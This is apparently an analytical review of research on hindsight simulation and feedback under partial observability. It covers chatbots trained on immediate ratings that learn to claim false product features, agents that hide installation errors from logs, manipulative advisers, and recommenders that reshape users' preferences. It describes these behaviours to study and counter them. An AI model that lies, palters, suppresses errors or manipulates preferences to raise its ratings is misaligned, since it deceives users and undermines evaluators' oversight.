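Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including what each television can really do. Let z be the customer's state of mind, including her beliefs about s. If the conversation ends at time k, the utility of what happens over the next N steps is

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here a_t is what she does at time t, and r is how good that step is for her given her preferences θ. The discount factor γ is below 1. EU(s, z) is the expected value of U if the world starts in state s and she starts in state of mind z.

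The foresight value is the utility she expects given her own beliefs, b:

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

The expected hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of the world model, P:

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

where w is the information the world model has.

The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In both, her state of mind, z, affects what she does next, as it should, because people ask for advice to help them decide. In the foresight value, which ordinary ratings approximate, z also determines the outcome she expects from her decision, so a chatbot that can change z can raise its own score.

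Suppose buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving without it is worth 0. A customer who thinks the television has 8K with probability p values the purchase at p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The television has only 4K. An honest chatbot tells her so and she leaves, while a dishonest one convinces her that it almost certainly has 8K and she buys it.

| Who predicts the outcome | Probability given to 8K | Score for honesty | Score for the lie |
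|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, after hearing the lie | 95% | 0 | 0.9 |
| A good world model | 5% | 0 | −0.9 |
| A poor world model | 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| A world model that read the lie and believed it | 95% | 0 | 0.9 |

The poor world model is wrong by 40 percentage points, but its simulations still favour honesty. Its error is the same whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by praising it. If two conversations lead to the same purchase, their outcomes come from the same distribution, so exaggerating more doesn't improve the simulated outcome. An inaccurate world model therefore doesn't necessarily create an incentive to deceive, but one that gave 8K a probability above 50% would reward the chatbot for talking her into the purchase.

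### Keeping the conversation out of the simulation

The argument requires that the world model's beliefs be independent of what the chatbot said. If the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The world model is then placed similarly to the people in the counterfactual oracle's reward mode, whom an answer can't influence because they never read it.

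The world model still needs the customer's decision as input, and that input could include the chatbot's claims. In the shopping task, she chooses one of four lettered options (three products or not buying), so the world model receives only a letter, without her reasons. If developers also passed on her reasons, such as "it has 8K resolution", the world model would receive the chatbot's false claim.

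The world model could also lose its independence if it shares weights with the chatbot. Liang and colleagues show that a chatbot's underlying model can serve as the world model. If developers kept updating that copy along with the chatbot, training for higher ratings might also make its simulations more optimistic, even with the conversation removed from the prompt. A frozen copy would prevent this.

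The chatbot can't influence an independently simulated outcome, but it can still influence the rating because the evaluator has read the conversation. For example, it might warn the customer that product labels often understate a television's resolution. When the simulation then shows a 4K label, she might assume the label is wrong and still give a high rating. With PPO, the chatbot could also find wording that the reward model overrates, because that model learns from hindsight ratings but scores new replies from their text.

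The simulation in *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lacks this protection. A language model predicts chains of events that could follow from a chatbot's advice, such as a change in employment after a new economic policy. The model then describes how the events would affect different groups of people, and the chatbot uses this feedback to revise its answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the revised answers beat those of three other methods at least 99% of the time on one safety benchmark and 50 to 55% of the time on a harder one.

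The model that predicts events takes the user's question and the chatbot's full response as input. If the chatbot insists that a policy has no side effects, the model might therefore predict fewer of them. The prediction has to depend partly on the response, because simulating a policy requires knowing what it is. Designers could reduce this dependence by giving the model the chatbot's recommendation without the arguments for it.

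Hindsight simulation also lacks MONA's protection against multi-step hacks. RLHS rewards the chatbot for what happens after the conversation, so the chatbot has a control incentive over the customer's decision. Liang and colleagues want this incentive, since good advice should lead to good decisions. The incentive is safe only to the extent that the simulated outcomes fairly measure which decisions are good.

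### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation has to stop at some point, and advice can have consequences after that. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. If an evaluator compares two chatbots by the utility of the first N steps, the difference she finds is within

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference over the whole future. The proof adds up everything the simulation leaves out. The first missing step can change the comparison by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min), the next by at most γ times as much, and so on, which gives a geometric series.

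For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The error bound is 9 at N = 0, about 1.09 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50.

Their theorem applies this bound to an evaluator who compares two outcomes and sometimes makes mistakes. If R and R′ are the long-run values of the outcomes, an ideal evaluator who could see the whole future would prefer the first with probability σ(β(R − R′)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently she chooses the better outcome. An evaluator who sees only N steps prefers the first with a probability in the range

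σ(β(R − R′ ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)))

Suppose that β is 1 and the first outcome is better by 0.5. The ideal evaluator would choose it 62% of the time. For an evaluator with 20 steps of hindsight, the theorem guarantees only that this figure is between 36% and 83%, so she might choose the worse outcome more often than the better one. With 50 steps, the figure is between 61% and 63%.

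The required length of the simulation depends heavily on how much the distant future matters. If γ is 0.99, the whole future is worth up to 100, and the bound after 50 steps is still about 60. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 750 steps. A shopper learns within a day whether her television has 8K, but someone who asks whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good.

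The theorem doesn't cover errors in the world model, because it assumes that the evaluator sees the outcomes that really follow. It also assumes that the person's preferences θ stay fixed, so it doesn't cover advice that changes what she wants. Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0. An evaluator in that case doesn't see the future, but their main concern is an evaluator who has been misled about it. The theorem therefore supports simulating far enough ahead, while the claim that hindsight prevents deception depends on the independence argument and the experiments.

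### Shopping, restaurants and courses

In the shopping task, each product has a price and eight features. A listing marks each feature as present or absent, or omits it, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions of each kind of product. The chatbot sees the listings, but the customer sees at most the prices. She needs one particular feature, and in some cases she also wants the lowest price.

The restaurant and course tasks have the same structure. Restaurants differ in features such as whether the pasta is fresh, and courses in features such as the instructor's background or whether students get a certificate.

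The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and said which shop had provided better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons to train each chatbot. The simulated customer also provided the feedback for ordinary training, so comparing the two training methods isolates the effect of showing an outcome first.

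They scored the customer's true utility as follows:

| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the feature she needs | −1 |
| Buys a product with the feature, when price isn't a priority | 1 |
| Buys a product with the feature, when price is a priority | Lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price she paid |

For example, if two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who cares about price gets a score of 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the other.

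In the main version of the method, partial hindsight, the customer learns about the product she bought but not about the others. The next table shows average results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
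| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while utility fell. A purchase can't score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Customers would have done better on average if they had all left without buying anything.

Hindsight simulation made utility positive but lowered ratings, as one would expect from a chatbot that sometimes has to tell customers the shop has nothing for them. No chatbot could get an average utility of 1 when some customers' best choice is to buy nothing.

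The last row is the best evidence for the independence argument. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but using it lowered utility by only 0.06. Developers may therefore not need a world model that is more capable than the chatbot, or one that is well aligned. But it is easy to simulate whether a television has a listed feature, so the result is little evidence of how much error the method could tolerate on other tasks.

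The choice of algorithm mattered more under immediate feedback than under partial hindsight, as Goodhart's law predicts. Under immediate feedback, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, produced a utility of −0.51, compared with −0.71 for PPO, which keeps generating new replies and optimizing for higher scores. Under partial hindsight, both reached 0.18.

Partial hindsight allowed some dishonesty, because customers never learned about the products they didn't buy. In one case, a chatbot recommended a suitable dishwasher for $950 without mentioning an equally suitable one for $770.

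### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers might react differently from real ones, so Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people in the United States. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and assigned 20 people to each. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half to a version trained with DPO on partial hindsight feedback.

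Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature or about prices before deciding whether to buy. The chatbots' replies had been generated in advance. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

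| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows that a company collecting only immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good, although one left people much worse off. People's immediate ratings were correlated with how well they actually did for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false claims was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0% for the one trained with hindsight.

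All the main differences were highly significant in the paper's statistical tests, but those tests treat the participants as independent. Everyone who asked the same chatbot about the same product saw the same prepared reply, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of replies than to one of 200 separate conversations. The differences are large enough that the shared replies probably don't change which chatbot did better, but they make the exact figures less certain.

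The shoppers were also pretending. They were told what to want, they spent none of their own money, and the session took about five minutes. Someone who has really waited a week for a television might be angrier about a lie, or might decide that 4K looks fine.

To check the simulated customer used in training, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using it for these simple choices, but agreement with a majority doesn't show that it would react like any particular person. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of the 10,000 comparisons that each chatbot learned from.

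### Effects outside the shop

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on others. Liang and colleagues tested their chatbots on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Hindsight training on shopping conversations improved performance on these questions, while ordinary training on such conversations made it worse.

They also tested Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, which measures how well a model detects made-up information in a text, and on a test of how closely a model's judgments about acceptable uses of personal data match people's. The HaluEval figures are the share of correct answers, and the privacy figure is a correlation.

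| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on shopping | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| After immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.603 |
| After hindsight feedback | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.664 |

On questions and summaries, most of the gap between the two methods exists because immediate feedback made the model worse. Hindsight feedback improved the original model by only one or two percentage points on these tasks, and by four on dialogue. Someone guessing yes or no would get about half the answers right, so none of these models was good at the task. The privacy result is more surprising, since the shopping task had nothing to do with personal data and the small model still beat GPT-4's score of 0.634. Learning to be honest about televisions may make a model more careful in general, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

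The same group studied the harm from immediate feedback more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The group gave the chatbots from the shopping task 3,600 scenarios and checked what each said about the cheapest product. Ordinary training made the chatbots more likely to claim that this product had the feature the customer wanted. The share of replies claiming this rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the chatbot didn't know whether the product had the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it knew the feature was missing.

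Ordinary training hadn't made the chatbot much more confused about the facts. Its beliefs, as estimated with multiple-choice questions, had changed less than its willingness to report them. The chatbot also paltered more, meaning it misled people with true statements, such as praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.

Paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, is a good test for any feedback method because an evaluator who checks each sentence will find nothing false. With hindsight feedback, the evaluator doesn't have to detect the deception. If the customer ends up with a product that doesn't meet her needs, the chatbot should get a lower rating whether it lied or misled her with selected facts. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues recommend hindsight simulation as a remedy for the behaviour they measured.

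### Harder advice

The experiments support the basic mechanism well, with results in the same direction across two models, several training algorithms and a group of real people. But the experiments used tasks where hindsight is unusually easy to provide. The customer has one absolute requirement, and she finds out at once whether the product meets it.

Much of the advice people want is harder to judge, even afterwards. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers doesn't know whether she would have recovered anyway. Someone who turns down a job never sees what it would have been like. People also value the same outcome differently, and Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the simulation to each user's goals and tolerance for risk. A world model would then have to predict much more than whether a feature is on a list.

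The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. A chatbot with 7 or 8 billion parameters found the simplest way to get good ratings, claiming that products had features they lacked, and hindsight removed the reward for this. A more capable chatbot could use subtler methods, such as preparing customers to excuse a bad outcome or steering them towards products that the world model overrates. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as models do, because better world models will simulate more realistic outcomes. That is plausible, but better chatbots will also be better at finding the world models' remaining mistakes, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

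Training with a simulated customer leaves a similar gap. The customer played by Llama-3.1-70B stated its requirement clearly, took the chatbot's claims at face value in the published examples, and judged the result by whether it got what it had asked for. A real customer may not know what she needs until she has used the product, and may blame herself for a bad choice that a chatbot encouraged. The shopping results don't show how a chatbot would change if it learned from people like her.

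### Ratings after real events

A small study has begun to collect hindsight feedback from people's own lives. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event. If someone asks for travel ideas and later gets a booking confirmation by email, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now change their rating. BITE covers nine topics, including shopping, job applications and relationships.

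Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which led to a second rating. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again, rather than simply because time had passed.

This fits the claim that people rate advice too generously before testing it, but the evidence is thin. The study had eight participants, and the change in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). A booking confirmation also doesn't prove that the chatbot's advice led to the booking. BITE doesn't train a model, so the study can't show whether real hindsight would produce better advice. Developers could still use its method to check a simulation, by comparing the ratings people give after simulated outcomes with those they give after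 real ones. Getting enough data would require many people to let software watch their browsing and email, which is why BITE asks for permission each time before sharing any browsing history.

Other researchers want feedback to cover much longer periods. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimized for people's well-being, proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained on signals such as whether users later regret a decision or make steady progress towards their goals. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, warn that immediate ratings miss harms that build up over many conversations, such as lost skills, emotional dependence and less patience with other people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise.

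Harms of this kind are difficult for hindsight simulation to predict safely. A conversation about televisions affects the customer mainly through what she buys, so the world model can simulate the outcome without reading the conversation. A doctor who stops practising a skill, or a lonely person who comes to rely on a chatbot, is affected by the conversations themselves. Some part of the simulation would have to read what the chatbot said to predict what happens to either of them, and the chatbot could then influence the prediction.

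## Hindsight when outcomes are hidden or wrongly simulated

A shopper soon finds out that her new television has only 4K resolution, but an assistant that works on her computer or manages her savings could do damage she never sees. Her rating a year later may then be as mistaken as an immediate one. Simulated consequences help only if they resemble what would really happen.

### Rating a record of events

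*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches a system under partial observability, meaning that its evaluator sees only part of what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early case in which people judging a robot hand from video sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it good ratings.

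In the model by Lang and colleagues, s is the true course of events, G(s) is its value to the evaluator, and o is the record she sees. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. She judges the record by the value she expects:

G_obs = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

RLHF trains the system to maximize G_obs. The system can do this by improving the events or by producing a record that makes the evaluator imagine better events than occurred.

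In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, and CUDA adds 10 if it installs and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point, because the user would rather know about it.

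Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, which is worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which is worth −5, so she values this log at −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
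| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator scores a failure as −4 if it appears in the log but −2 if it is hidden, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent gets a higher score than the truly best policy would, and it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than that policy would.

An evaluator suspicious enough to give a hidden failure a probability above five in six would remove the agent's incentive to hide errors. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the driver hides a failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but she would value that log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly because the log shows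 what happened. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because logging the attempt shows her that it isn't hiding anything.

Overjustification occurs when an agent accepts a worse result so that the evaluator underestimates its performance less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour going through last week's work with her adviser, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

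They prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever RLHF leads to a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is really worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the apparent value is higher and the true value is lower, the evaluator must be overestimating more or underestimating less.

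Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small settings where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. Training with an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of them, though in one case only by luck. In the setting from the table, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so no amount of feedback can show how the evaluator values each case separately. Developers also wouldn't have an exact model of a real person's beliefs, a limitation that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges in its own version of the idea.

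### When waiting doesn't help

Asking for the rating later helps only if the damage eventually becomes visible. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that the user runs a program that needs CUDA. The chance that she has discovered the hidden failure is 65% after ten weeks and 88% after twenty. If the agent had instead switched off her backups, she would find out only when she needed one. If it had leaked her files, she might never find out, so even a rating ten years later might not reflect the leak.

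Simulating further ahead doesn't help if the evaluator still can't see the damage. Liang and colleagues treat partial observability as a separate problem from the one hindsight simulation addresses.

Waiting can even make ratings worse if the system controls what the evaluator sees later. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. After a year of false monthly statements, she would probably trust the system more than after the first. Statements sent directly by her bank would help much more than waiting another year. Lang and colleagues exclude such deception from their analysis by assuming that the record depends only on the state of the world.

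Ratings from real chatbot users fit this distinction between visible and invisible harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but above average when it had distorted someone's beliefs about reality. One explanation is that people can notice and regret something they did, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it. Because the study compared different conversations, it doesn't show how any one person's rating changed.

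### How closely simulated users match people

A simulation can show an evaluator things she would never see in real life, such as a failed installation that left no error in the log. This is an advantage over waiting for real outcomes, but only if the simulation is accurate. If a model also simulates the user, it has to predict both what she would do and how she would rate the result.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users against 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI models. The people either got help with a maths problem or wrote a document with the model, and then rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the user in new conversations with the same models, and a language model rated those conversations.

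The team compared the two sets of ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With basic prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. These figures rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of the person it was imitating, including details such as message length and how that person gave feedback. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

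These figures support using simulated users to rank AI models, but they are weaker evidence about individual ratings. Each correlation compares 27 group averages, such as one model's average rating on the hardest maths problems, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point 42% of the time. The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulator was meant to match, which developers wouldn't have for a new situation.

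Simulators tend to behave like a generic user. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) addressed this by simulating a person from a written description, comparing the result with her real conversation, and revising the description to correct the differences. After ten rounds, a language model's average rating of the resemblance had risen from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10, still far from a perfect match. The researchers also trained a small model to write better descriptions without these rounds, and its descriptions improved simulations of the same people on new tasks.

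*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested the same AI agent with real and simulated customers on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones, partly because simulated customers volunteered more information. On a combined index of behaviour, task success and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Instructions written to correct the known differences between simulated and real customers lowered one simulator's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

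The benchmark's automatic check, which tests whether the final database is correct, was not a good substitute for people's judgement either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed.

### Errors that training can exploit

Whether the assistant can influence a simulated user's errors matters more than how large they are, as with an inaccurate world model. Suppose an airline's assistant has failed to change a booking. Admitting this deserves a rating of 3 out of 5, while a vague assurance that everything is fine deserves a 2.

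| Error in the simulated rating | Average for admitting the failure | Average for the vague assurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Random, up to a point either way | 3 | 2 |
| One point too high for every reply | 4 | 3 |
| Two points too high for vague assurances | 3 | 4 |

Random errors average out, although training then needs more ratings. Adding a point to every rating doesn't change which reply is rated higher, like the offset in decoupled approval. Only the last error rewards the assistant for misleading customers. A simulated customer who rarely complains could introduce this error, because a real customer would be angrier about the vague assurance.

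A fixed simulator tends to repeat its mistakes in similar conversations, even though they may look random to a researcher. Training can exploit these mistakes, as it can exploit a flawed model of users' preferences.

A high correlation doesn't rule out such errors. If few of the nine models in the SimulatorArena tests gave vague assurances, the simulator could overrate those assurances with hardly any effect on the correlation. But an assistant trained on the simulator's ratings would learn to give vague assurances often, so the simulator would be wrong much more often than in the tests.

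*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States and found that simulations underestimated an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. A single correction for all tasks would not be enough, because subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would make the underestimates on the hardest tasks worse.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on ratings from simulated users. They trained the simulators on about 130,000 real conversations. Before each reply, the simulator writes down what the user is thinking and rates the assistant from 1 to 5. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with a separate judge model, and took less than half the computation.

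The simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with the reference ratings, depending on the simulator's size. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, had inferred the reference ratings from the conversations; the users hadn't provided them. Users' messages often contain little evidence for such ratings, and Gemini classed the user's reaction as neutral in about 85% of cases. When Gemini itself simulated the users, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.49.

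Naous and colleagues also told Gemini to base the user's thoughts only on things a user could notice. This makes the simulation more realistic but also reproduces partial observability, so a perfect simulation of the person reading the installation log would reward the agent for hiding errors, just as she would. Hindsight feedback therefore needs an evaluator who reacts like a real person but knows more than she would.

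### People who rate the same advice twice

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice and rated it before and after learning about its hidden aim. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer people towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their money. About half the participants saw warnings during the conversation that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained its possible motives. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them.

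Everyone rated the advice from 1 to 7, learned what the chatbot had been trying to do, and rated the advice again.

| Rating of the advice | No warnings, before | After | Warnings, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

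Learning the truth made people more critical of the advice. But even afterwards, those who hadn't seen warnings rated it slightly better on every question than those who had seen warnings did before learning the truth. A favourable first impression may therefore affect later ratings, which would weaken hindsight feedback from anyone who has been through a manipulative conversation.

People may react more strongly to a bad outcome than to a bad motive. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, average ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by about a quarter of the scale after customers learned whether their purchase met their needs. In the study by Smith and colleagues, helpfulness ratings fell by about a tenth of the scale among people without warnings. These results are only roughly comparable because the studies used different chatbots and questions. But a customer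 who learns that her television lacks 8K knows which claim was false, while someone who learns that a chatbot had a hidden aim still has to work out which parts of its advice to distrust.

Participants in the study by Smith and colleagues had no time to follow the advice and see what happened. They all learned about the hidden aim, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of answering the same questions again. Their trust in AI assistants in general also fell. For example, among those who had seen no warnings, agreement that AI assistants are honest about their intentions dropped from 5.03 to 4.52. A delayed rating may therefore partly reflect what someone has since learned about other AI systems, which would make it a less precise signal for training the system that gave the advice.

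## What each design blocks and which routes of influence remain

Even an evaluator who knows exactly how things turned out will judge them by her own preferences, which the system may have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide which version of a person should judge a system that can change her. Each either rewards influence that she may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

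### People whose preferences change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, where the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ. This state includes everything about her that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the cognitive state, with probabilities

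T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so different versions of the same person can score the same event differently. If one policy is best according to every version the person could become, the system should follow it. If no policy is, designers have to decide which version's reward function counts.

In the main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual views.

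| Who scores the step | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his usual views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

An engagement-maximizing recommender scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing is worth 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A recommender that plans at least three steps ahead therefore always converts Bob, although every one of those steps would score −100 by Bob's original preferences.

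The same numbers can also describe a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once nudged, she feels energetic and wants more nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers can't do both, because the numbers are identical in the two cases.

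Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a reluctant poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was a poet, he would dislike it and score each further step at −10.

The next table shows what a system would do under each of the eight objectives if Bob starts with his usual views and Derek starts with his ambition.

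| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
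| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no credit for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

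Natural-shifts reward most closely matches path-specific objectives and the penalty on preference shifts. It fails in the poet example because Derek would keep wanting to be a poet if the assistant left him alone. The assistant hasn't influenced the version of Derek who judges it, but that version still favours an action that makes Derek miserable.

### Early preferences, late preferences and short horizons

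Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can cause preference lock-in, where the system keeps those preferences as they were when developers recorded them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, a recommender would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would convert him back if he lost interest. Asking about his preferences again every few months might not help, because after months of reading conspiracy theories he would ask for more.

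Lock-in can also stop people from trying new things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player starts out caring only about serving dishes but comes to like whatever job he does. A robot that judged itself by his initial tastes would stop him from picking up an onion, even when that would improve the team's score, because he might start to enjoy cooking with onions.

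An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization and ignores later changes is a little more flexible, because it replans using the person's latest preferences. If Bob happened to lose interest in conspiracy theories, the agent would stop showing them to him, and if Derek came to hate poetry, it would let him stop. But it would still push Derek to start, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he wanted them.

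Final preferences seem a better standard because people often learn from experience. However, this standard rewards the system for making people easy to please by the end, and it ignores objections from their earlier selves. The system gains from converting Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100. RLHF for language models resembles this objective because raters compare replies after reading them.

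Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step can reward a system for influencing her even if she prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. Suppose she initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, the system would earn 50 points by never influencing her and 185 by influencing her at every step except the last, because she scores both options higher once influenced.

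A short horizon removes some of these incentives. It prevents a system from learning influence that takes several steps or is rewarded late, as Bob's conversion is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study a simple setting in which a person can change from one version to another but cannot change back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change if the average long-run reward is higher afterward than the system could achieve without it.

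But some influence earns reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, and only a longer horizon captures that loss of trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Yet a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a recommender to learn to addict people. The right length depends on which kinds of influence are possible, and designers may not know that in advance.

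### Influence that every version endorses

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose to allow influence only if every version of the person prefers the result to what would have happened without the system. A policy π passes this test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the total reward that version θ expects, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The ParetoUD objective then picks a passing policy such that no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

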